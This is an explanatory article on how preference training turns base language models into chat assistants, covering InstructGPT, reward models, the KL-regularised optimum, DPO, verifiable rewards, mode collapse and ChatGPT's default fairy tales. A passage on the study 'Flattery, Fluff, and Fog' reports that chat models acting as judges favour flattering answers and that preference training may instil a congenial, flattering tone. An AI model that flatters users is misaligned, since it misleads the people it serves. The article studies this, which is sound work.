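# How preference training turns a base language model into a chat assistant, and what this means for studying the base model

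## Base models, chat assistants and the training between them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents to produce a base model, which can continue any kind of text, such as a news report or a recipe. The assistants people talk to, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are chat models. Developers make a chat model by giving a base model a second round of training, called post-training, which uses example answers, people's preferences and other signals to train it to reply to requests. Researchers who want to know what a network learned from its documents often have only the chat model to study, so they need to know what post-training changes.

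Given the prompt "Tell me a story", a chat model responds with a story. A base model continues the prompt with words likely to come next, and in many documents that contain those four words, no story follows. They might open a forum post, followed by the rest of the post. They might be the first item in a list of writing exercises, followed by the second. Or a child might say them in a novel, and the mother might answer that it is late. The base model may also produce a story, but the four words are not enough to determine which kind of document it is continuing.

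Real base models do behave this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prints outputs from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, beside outputs from InstructGPT, the assistant trained from it. One prompt, in French, asked for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began the story. GPT-3 followed a question about some code with four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam, and followed a nonsense question about eating socks after meditation with a dialogue of further questions and answers. Fortune (2022) gave an example in English, saying that a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well produce more phrases of the same sort. Ouyang and colleagues chose their prompts to show the contrast, though they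 did not select among the outputs, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. The examples therefore show that a base model can continue a bare instruction instead of following it, but they are little guide to how often this happens.

### Predicting and sampling text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Numbers called weights determine the network's behaviour. Pretraining trains the network on documents, adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is the only objective, but the network also gains knowledge because good prediction often requires it. For example, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding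 long multiplication.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 make a passage with probability 0.01. These products shrink quickly, so researchers use the log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities (here about −4.6). It measures how likely a piece of text is under a model, even if the model would never write that text unprompted.

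To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. For example, if three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they keep those values at T = 1 and become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the first candidate's probability approaches one. A second setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the most likely tokens, keeping the smallest set whose probabilities total at least p.

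Sampling settings change how varied a model's output looks, even though they are not part of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended temperature for their base model was 1.0. If they had used each model's recommended settings, they could not have separated the effect of training from the effect of the settings.

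### An assistant by prompting alone

The four words "Tell me a story" do not identify a document, so one remedy is to supply more of the document. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Two of them wrote fourteen fictional conversations, totalling 4,600 words, between a human and an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. They put these conversations before the user's message, formatted the message as the human's next turn, and had the model continue from the point where the assistant speaks. The most likely continuation is then a reply like the assistant's earlier ones.

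The prompt worked fairly well. The models often avoided harmful behaviour even though it contained no example of the assistant refusing a dangerous request. When contractors compared versions, a shorter prompt with one conversation seemed to do worse than the full prompt with fourteen. Askell and colleagues left models with no prompt out of the comparison because they would rarely keep to the dialogue format or stop at the right place. For one test of word prediction, they presented the test passage as the assistant's draft in reply to "Can you tell me a story?".

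The underlying network was still continuing a transcript. If nothing stopped it after the assistant's answer, it wrote the human's next turn too, typically a thank-you. When the team measured toxic language, these invented thank-yous lowered the toxicity scores more than the prompt did, so the team had to block the tokens that begin a human turn. In ordinary use, the software cut off the output where the next human turn began.

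Present-day chatbots keep both parts of this arrangement. A chat template, a set of special markers, separates the user's text from the model's. A system prompt, which the developer places before the conversation and the user usually doesn't see, sets the scene. The sample prompts of Ouyang and colleagues include early versions of such instructions. One describes an AI assistant that is helpful, creative, clever and very friendly, and another describes Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically. Anyone who studies a chatbot through its public website is therefore studying a network plus some hidden text, and may attribute to training a habit that comes from that text.

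Prompting and training also differ in kind. Write P(X) for the probabilities a model gives to text X, and C for the prompt. Prompting asks the model for P(X|C), the probabilities given that C came first. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of text, changes P(X) itself. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 1 to 63. Put them in the prompt and the model expects 64 next. Train on them and the model comes to expect lists like that one, but it does not open with 64. (The two can be joined: the team also trained a model to reproduce, without the prompt, the probabilities it had given with the prompt.)

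### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward

Developers went beyond prompting and trained base models further, and InstructGPT is the standard example. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first. It continues next-token training on prompts paired with answers that people wrote as demonstrations. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. Contractors wrote about 11,300 of them, because few people were sending plain instructions to a base model, and OpenAI's customers supplied the rest. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 88 for the customers'. The team trained the model on this data for sixteen passes. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but human ratings of its answers kept improving with more passes.

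In the second stage the contractors judged. For each of about 33,000 prompts a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. From these pairs the team trained a reward model: a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single score instead of token probabilities. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimises

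−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split between raters. A lead of one point predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of three points 95%. Only differences count, so a score means nothing on its own.

Each comparison was usually judged by just one of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, the reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%. What the models had learned therefore carries over to other people, at least those hired and instructed in the same way. OpenAI's researchers had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The researchers suspect this is partly why InstructGPT said there was no way to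 accurately predict what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin.

The third stage was reinforcement learning, on about 31,000 customer prompts with no human answers attached. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity it maximises is the score minus a penalty:

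r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the model from the first stage gave it. An answer that has become ten times as probable receives a penalty of 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. It is meant to keep the model from drifting toward odd text that the reward model scores too highly. Because the penalty measures distance from the SFT model and not from GPT-3, it keeps the assistant close to the demonstrations, and close to web text only to the extent that the SFT model stayed close to it.

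Training this way lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third stage recovered most of the loss, and the name InstructGPT usually refers to the version trained with this mix. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. They rated GPT-3 without such a prompt lowest, then GPT-3 with a good prompt, then the SFT model, and rated the models trained with reinforcement learning highest. So a well-written prompt could provide part of the improvement that seems to come from human feedback, and training on demonstrations could provide another part.

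This is one reason to be careful with the term RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's announcement of InstructGPT, uses the term for training on both demonstrations and rankings, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts supervised fine-tuning as the first of RLHF's three stages. In the narrower and more useful sense, RLHF means only the comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning against it. A claim that "RLHF makes models bland" could be true in only one of these senses.

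A model's default is what it does when the prompt leaves style or viewpoint open. Mode collapse is the concentration of outputs on a few answers where many would be acceptable, as when a model keeps writing the same kind of story. Steerability is how well the model adopts another style or viewpoint when told to. A model can have a very narrow default and still be highly steerable.

### How pipelines have changed since 2022

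The reward model was the first part to become optional. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, DPO, which trains on preference pairs directly. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact best solution, a reweighting of the reference model's probabilities by reward. Run backwards, that solution expresses the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, and the expression can take the reward's place in the preference formula. The loss becomes

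−log σ( β log[ π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] )

with π_ref as the reference model. Training raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, each measured against where it started. There is no separate network to train and no reinforcement learning, but the comparisons remain, and so does the KL constraint: as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, it now works implicitly, through the reference model.

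AI models now also supply some of the preference feedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers trained an assistant with no human labels for harmfulness, using feedback from a model guided by a list of written principles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes AI feedback as a major trend and attributes this to its much lower cost than human feedback. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its published account of how it built and tested them, still lists preference selection among its crowd workers' tasks. But a judge model can pass on its own biases, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, so a default in a recent chat model may come from another model's preferences rather than a human rater's.

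In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code runs correctly, so human preferences don't affect the score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes both this method and a hybrid for open-ended tasks, in which a language model grades an answer against a list of explicit criteria. Verifiable rewards can only strengthen attempts the model already makes, which matters when asking where a model's abilities come from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed. Every attempt failed in the same way and the reward stayed flat until supervised fine-tuning got the model to produce attempts worth grading. The same guide reports that developers of reasoning systems and agents often skip preference tuning.

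Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best-documented recent pipeline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data and intermediate models for three versions trained from the same base model. Think reasons at length before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues give the data sizes for the 7-billion-parameter versions, which are on a very different scale from InstructGPT's.

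| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 13,000 prompts, answers by people | about 2.3 million examples, answers by two other models |
| Preferences | rankings for about 33,000 prompts, used to train a reward model | about 200,000 pairs, used directly in DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 prompts, scores from the reward model, KL penalty | about 105,000 prompts, verifiable rewards, no KL penalty |

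The order of the stages also varies. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that is first trained with SFT, then learns to imitate a stronger model's token probabilities on drafts it wrote itself, and finally goes through reinforcement learning on several rewards at once, partly using human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that companies usually repeat the pipeline, revising the preference data and reward models as they go. "After RLHF" is therefore rarely a precise description of a commercial chatbot.

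### Three meanings of "the underlying model"

Suppose a chat model tells a fairy tale every time it is asked for a story, and a researcher wonders whether the underlying model has the same tendency. This could mean any of three questions, which can have different answers. The first is what the network writes without post-training, which the researcher could check by running the earlier version. The second is whether the chat model can still write detective stories and war stories. The third is how common fairy tales are in the training documents.

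In the first sense, the underlying model is a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, in this case just before post-training. Researchers can run and measure it directly. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base checkpoints with the finished models, and for the Olmo and Apertus families it also follows the checkpoints saved after individual stages. Base checkpoints can be hard to obtain. Ettinger and colleagues note that even Qwen 3 32B, whose finished weights are public, has no released base model. A base checkpoint may also have already been trained on assistant-like text. For example, the later part of Olmo 3's base training deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces.

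The second sense is the knowledge still held in the chat model's weights. OpenAI had this in mind when it wrote that its training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It argued that post-training could not have taught the model much because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The figures from Ouyang and colleagues are consistent with this, with about 65 units of computation for SFT and reinforcement learning against 3,640 for pretraining. But the argument applies only to what post-training can add, not to what it can damage, and the fall in reading and translation scores shows that either the knowledge or the model's use of it had suffered.

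Better evidence comes from tools that break a network's internal activity into recognisable features. Marks and colleagues, who hold that post-training mainly refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate, note that tools fitted to a base model typically still work on its post-trained version. This suggests that much of the base model's internal representation survives. *Represented but misread* distinguishes what a model represents from how it reads that out, and holds that post-training changes the readout. If that is right, a chat model's failure to produce something is weak evidence that it has lost the knowledge.

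The third sense is the distribution of the training text, meaning which documents the developers used and in what proportions. A base model's probabilities estimate this distribution imperfectly. The distribution also differs from that of the internet, because developers choose what to include. Ettinger and colleagues started with 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, drew on it selectively, repeated material they rated highly, and ended up with a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens. The share of fairy tales in that mix depends on those choices as well as on what people have written. Outsiders can count the fairy tales because the Olmo team published the mix, but only the developer can do this for a model whose training corpus is secret.

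## How rater preferences become a model's habits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can turn a mild preference among raters into something a model does almost every time. The training objective has an exact optimal solution, which shows how far a preference of a given size will move a model and how much a habit of the finished assistant reveals about the base model.

### The objective and its best solution

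For a prompt x, the reinforcement learning stage looks for the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

This is the per-answer quantity from InstructGPT's third stage, averaged (E) over the answers y that the model writes. In InstructGPT, the reference model π_ref was the SFT model, so "reference model" below usually means a model already trained on demonstrations.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) describe a problem they call distribution collapse. Without the KL penalty, any probability on a second-best answer lowers the average reward, so the model with the highest average reward always gives the top-scoring answer, or picks among several that tie. This would hold even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had tried every possible answer.

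With the penalty, there is exactly one best model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that maximising reward under a KL penalty is the same task as matching a particular target distribution, π*. Rearranging the formula for π* to isolate the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, the model in training, and the second is largest when π equals π*, because the divergence is then zero.

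Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs using evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. On this reading, preference training reweights text that the reference model could already write. The account is idealised, and Korbak and colleagues note that it does not yet explain why reward in experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

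The most useful form of the result compares two answers, a and b, because Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

If the two answers get the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. So where raters had no preference, a chat model's ratios are evidence about the reference model's. If the rewards differ by Δr, training multiplies the ratio by exp(Δr/β), so halving β squares the multiplier.

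Notation varies between papers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses τ in place of β, and Dymetman often uses λ = 1/β. Some papers use the letter β for that inverse, so a large β in those papers means a weak penalty.

### From one story in ten to nine in ten

Suppose a reference model, asked for a story, opens with "Once" 10% of the time, with "It" another 10%, and with "Happy" 5%. After "Once" it usually writes a competent conventional tale. After "Happy" it writes a poor imitation of Tolstoy. The reward model scores only the finished story, but reinforcement learning credits that score to every token, including the first. The probability of "Once" therefore changes with what tends to follow it, even hundreds of tokens later.

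For simplicity, suppose all "Once" stories earn the same reward and all other stories earn a slightly lower one. Raising the share of "Once" stories from 10% to 90% changes their odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. This requires exp(gap/β) = 81, so the reward gap is β ln 81, or about 4.4β. At β = 0.1, the gap is about 0.44.

Under the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, the formula used to train reward models, that gap of 0.44 means that 61% of raters prefer the "Once" story. So a 61–39 split is enough to raise the share of stories with that opening from 10% to 90%. With the same raters and β halved to 0.05, the share rises to 99.9%.

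Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so training multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, which is 10 when β = 0.1. The table shows the share of "Once" stories in the best solution when the starting share is 10%.

| β | Raters split 51–49 | Raters split 61–39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 14.7% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 90% |
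| 0.05 | 20% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 86% | over 99.99% |

The share stops at 90% for β = 0.1 because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. Going from 10% to 90% raises the average reward by 0.35 and the penalty by 0.18. Going from 90% to 99% would raise the reward by another 0.040 but the penalty by another 0.047. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model, but many small steps can add up to a large change, and only the KL penalty measures the total distance from the reference.

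The reward gap needed to produce a habit also depends on how common the habit was in the reference model. If the reference model already opened half its stories with "Once", a gap of only 2.2β would raise that to 90%. At β = 0.1, this corresponds to about 55% of raters preferring "Once". A model that started at 90% would stay there even if raters had no preference. A researcher who sees a chat model open nine stories in ten the same way cannot tell which of these reference models it came from. In principle, the researcher could recover the reference model's odds from β and the reward gap by dividing out the exponential, but this magnifies errors in the gap. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the gap changes the estimated odds by a factor of 2.7.

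Real stories with the same opening also vary in quality. How much an opening gains then depends on the average of exp(r/β) over its stories, and the best stories contribute most to that average. Suppose that β = 0.1, every "Once" story has a reward of 0.44, and half of the "It" stories have a reward of 0.6 and the other half 0. The "It" stories have a lower average reward (0.3), but the best solution multiplies their weight by about 200 and that of the "Once" stories by 81. To reach this solution, the model has to learn to write only the good "It" stories. Early in training, the bad ones still lower the average reward for "It", which pushes the model toward "Once".

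Developers do not always fix β in advance. According to RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL divergence from the reference model, and a controller adjusted β by at most 2% per update to stay near that target.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this amplification is unfair. They worry about "preference collapse", in which a model disregards what a minority of people want. In their example, raters split 51–49, and a model trained without the penalty gives the majority's answer every time. The penalty softens this effect but adds another bias, because the reference model's habits carry over. If raters are evenly divided between a reply that suggests coffee and one that suggests tea, and the reference model suggests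 coffee nine times in ten, the trained model will continue to do so even with a perfect reward model.

One proposed method replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards spread-out output, so that the optimal model favors each response in the same proportion as the raters do. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a variant of this method reduced the divergence between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still far from a match.

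### When raters favour familiar text

In the "Once" example, raters preferred one kind of story. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's range of answers can narrow even when raters think many answers are equally good. They say people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, citing psychological findings such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they have often met. They call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias.

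Their model of it splits the reward into two parts that matter here:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

The first part is how well the answer does the task. The second rewards text that a base model finds probable, with a weight α. Substituting this into the best solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y)/β )

Among answers that do the task equally well, the last factor is constant, so training raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than one. If α/β = 5, the power is six, and two jokes that the reference model produced in a ratio of 3:1 appear in a ratio of 729:1. This has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature to one sixth, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens and is part of the weights.

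When a trained model always does the same thing, a researcher can't tell from its outputs alone which of the two mechanisms produced the habit. If it came from typicality bias, it was already the reference model's most likely answer, and training made it more frequent. If it came from a preference for some quality, it may have been rare before training, as "Once" was.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt, where both answers had the same correctness rating, and measured how probable each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 under Llama and 0.65 under GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A difference of one standard deviation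 in typicality multiplied the odds of being judged more helpful by 1.42 under Llama and 1.47 under GLM. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness rather than matching on it, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

A second check in *Verbalized Sampling* covered five smaller base models and four preference datasets. In samples of 2,500 pairs, the base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability between 52% and 62% of the time. Every figure is above 50%, although the lowest is within sampling error of it. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, so the check doesn't measure only human preferences.

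These estimates are better evidence that the bias exists than they are for the size of the exponent. The regression that gave an α of 0.57 used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which for a 100-token answer is 100 times the average. The same bias therefore corresponds to an α of 0.0057 in the formula. At β = 0.1, that gives a power of about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 that comes from putting 0.57 into the formula directly. A ratio of 3:1 would become 3.2:1, far below 729:1.

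The bias could still have a large effect on a model. If the model's rewards reproduce the raters' odds, then at β = 0.1 a difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplies the model's odds in favor of the more typical answer by 1.42^10, or about 33. But the data don't establish the uniform sharpening that the formula describes, in which the spread among short, equally good answers almost disappears.

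Some of the "bias" that Zhang and colleagues measured may be a preference for good writing. They matched the answers only on correctness, and text to which a base model assigns high probability may also be clearer or better organised. Collecting more votes would not settle the matter. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that if all raters share a leaning toward some attribute, their votes look exactly as they would if the attribute were a real merit. Researchers can therefore use votes to learn how raters differ, but not to tell whether a preference they all share reflects taste or quality.

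Their result also shows that treating a shared leaning of size c as quality rather than bias multiplies the trained model's odds of showing the attribute by exp(c/β). Someone has to choose between the two, and ordinary preference training treats everything raters favour as quality by default.

Typicality bias does not necessarily narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, but reports that outputs can also be more varied than the target they are compared with, depending on the model and dataset.

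### Flattery, length and lists

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five preferences that have nothing to do with familiarity in general: long answers, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The study tested four reward models and three commercial chat models acting as judges.

Long answers tend to differ from short ones in other ways too, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of length. The team therefore had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite it again without the feature, so that both versions had traces of rewriting. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the flattering version began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The team made 100 pairs for each feature and had three people judge every pair.

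The preference models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. But people like lists too, at least in answers to one-sentence questions, and the reward models disagreed with the majority about lists in only about 15% of cases.

The results for flattery were different. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it no more often than people did, but the chat models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. If the congenial tone of chat assistants comes from preference training, these figures suggest that outright flattery comes more from AI feedback than from human raters. However, the experiment used exaggerated flattery, and people who are indifferent to that may still reward ordinary warmth. A model can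 also learn a congenial tone from demonstrations of polite answers, before any answers are compared.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, raters had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Under the shortcut from the "Once" example, with β = 0.1, these margins could raise lists from 10% of the reference model's answers to about 98% after training, and jargon from 10% to about 39%. This is only an illustration, since the answers also differed in other ways and the real assistants' β is unknown.

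A reward model may also exaggerate what it learned. On the rewritten pairs, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The training data therefore explain part of the problem, but much of it remained after the correction.

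A reward model that scores the list higher 89.5% of the time could be doing so by a small or a large margin, and the change in the language model depends on that margin. The percentage alone can't be put into the formula as if it were a share of human votes.

Ferrara and colleagues tested how a known rater bias affects a language model. They ended each answer in a dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated sixty raters who on average favoured certain names. The bias was moderate, enough to give the favoured signature about 70% of the votes when the answers were otherwise equal. The model used the signatures equally often before DPO, but gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96 afterwards. Estimating the raters' bias during training and keeping it out of the model removed 81 to 95% of the shift.

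The results were less clear-cut with real raters. On MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 identified people, DPO made answers longer, and the same correction removed about half of the increase. The simulations are stronger evidence that DPO amplifies a shared leaning, because Ferrara and colleagues knew the size of the leaning in advance, but the MultiPref results better show how cleanly it can be removed in practice.

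### Whether the objective itself calls for collapse

All of this describes training that works as intended. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the best solution to the training objective is concentrated on a few answers, so a better training algorithm would only get closer to that solution.

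Under the ratio formula, a difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.0044 multiplies the odds by 81, though it corresponds to human votes splitting only 50.1 to 49.9. Noise in the reward model could easily produce a gap that small.

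The other reason concerns answers with equal rewards, which are common when a program marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose a mathematics problem has two valid solutions and the reference model produces them in a ratio of 99:1. Both earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 99:1 for every value of β. Lowering β only makes correct answers more common relative to wrong ones. This is collapse in a weaker sense, since training preserves a lack of variety that the reference model already had.

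Their remedy changes the rewards. It picks a good answer that has high probability under the reference model, then gives the other good answers a bonus to offset their lower probability, so that all of them end up equally likely. In the example, with β = 0.1, the rare solution would need a bonus of 0.46. They report that this makes output more varied without reducing quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules.

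Other researchers explain mode collapse differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the first term of the objective, the average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute it to the type of penalty. The usual one, the "reverse" KL divergence, averages over the trained model's own answers, so answers the model has stopped giving barely affect it. Penalties that average over the reference model's answers rise whenever the trained model stops giving one of them. In Li et al.'s experiments on mathematics and database queries, training with such penalties improved both the accuracy of single attempts and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

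This finding can be right even though GX-Chen and colleagues found that swapping in the "forward" KL divergence does not by itself keep a model diverse. They show that no weak penalty guarantees variety when the rewards are uneven, while Li et al. show that one choice of penalty did better than another in their tasks.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the best solution, because that solution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential, which is never zero.

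The proof is correct, and GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula. The disagreement is over the word "collapse". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses it to mean that some answers become impossible, but the sense that matters to a user is that the other answers stop appearing. With a reward gap of 0.44 and β = 0.001, the disfavoured answer becomes about 10^191 times less likely relative to the favoured one, so no one will ever see it, even though it is still possible.

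Sampling settings can eliminate openings that still have some probability after training. If "Once" has a 96% probability of being the first token, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only that token. The user then sees every response begin with "Once", although the network gives the other openings a combined probability of 4%. A researcher can recover that 4% by reading the network's probabilities directly, but not through the chat window.

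### What finite training can lose

The proof concerns the exact optimum, which a real network may not reach. Dymetman distinguishes between cases where the network cannot represent the optimum and cases where it can but training does not find it.

A very small example illustrates the first obstacle. Models generate sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, so there are 27 possible sequences. The reward is 1 for the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match, and 0 for the rest. The reference model can use both earlier tokens to choose the last one. The model in training can use only the token immediately before, so it cannot directly use the first token to choose a matching last one.

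The exact optimum at β = 0.1 would put nearly all its probability on the nine valid sequences and keep the reference model's proportions among them. The restricted model instead put 97% of its probability on one sequence, the first token repeated three times. Repeating a token reliably makes the ends match without keeping track of the first token. At β = 0.2, the restricted model spread 97% over the three sequences that repeat a single token. In both cases, the other six valid sequences received almost no probability, though they should have had about half between them.

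Other models with the same restriction come much closer to the ideal proportions, so the objective made this model deviate from them. But one of those models produces a valid sequence only 39% of the time, and few developers would accept that in exchange for variety.

Even without the restriction, a model that could represent the optimum collapsed when the penalty was weak, because the early push toward valid answers concentrated it on a single sequence before it could settle near the right proportions. Starting from a model trained with a stronger penalty reduced the collapse considerably. A network with billions of weights is far more flexible than this toy model, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Still, it describes how training could eliminate answers that should remain according to the formula.

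Sampling also affects what the model learns, because reinforcement learning adjusts a model using answers it has just written. A kind of story with a probability of one in a million will probably never appear in a run of a few hundred thousand samples, so it will probably never be rewarded or penalized directly. Its probability still changes, because training on other stories changes the model's weights.

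Some developers also drop the KL penalty, as the Olmo team did for the verifiable-reward stage of Olmo 3 Think. The formula for the best solution then no longer applies. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a hundred different correct answers in their original proportions. Which one training produces depends on the starting point and the path training takes. After training without the penalty, the ratio between two equally rewarded answers is therefore not reliable evidence of their ratio before training.

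## Fairy tales and other default stories from chatbots

People who asked ChatGPT for a story in early 2023, without saying what kind, usually got a fairy tale with a happy ending. Bill Benzon, who has long studied language and literature, collected several hundred of these stories and argued that they are clues to how the underlying network organises stories. Larger studies have since found other stock plots in newer chatbots. All of this research relies on the output of finished chat models. It is good evidence of what assistants do by default, but only some of it bears on base models.

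### Benzon's experiments with ChatGPT

Benzon repeatedly gave ChatGPT four prompts. One was "Tell me a story", and the others asked for a hero's story, a realistic one and a true one. (His collection *Stories by ChatGPT* (2023) has "real" instead of "realistic".) He described the results in the comments under *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, when he had more than 300 stories from various prompts. The plain request and the request for a hero almost always produced fairy tales, with witches, dragons and peasants. In the realistic stories, the events were always physically possible. Requests for a true story produced stories about real people, and for a while ChatGPT kept choosing the pilot Sully Sullenberger and the education activist Malala Yousafzai.

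The plain request repeatedly produced the story of Jack and the beanstalk. Jack was sometimes a boy living with his mother, sometimes a farmer with a wife and two children, and sometimes a woodcutter, but every version had a beanstalk and a giant. The other three prompts never produced this story.

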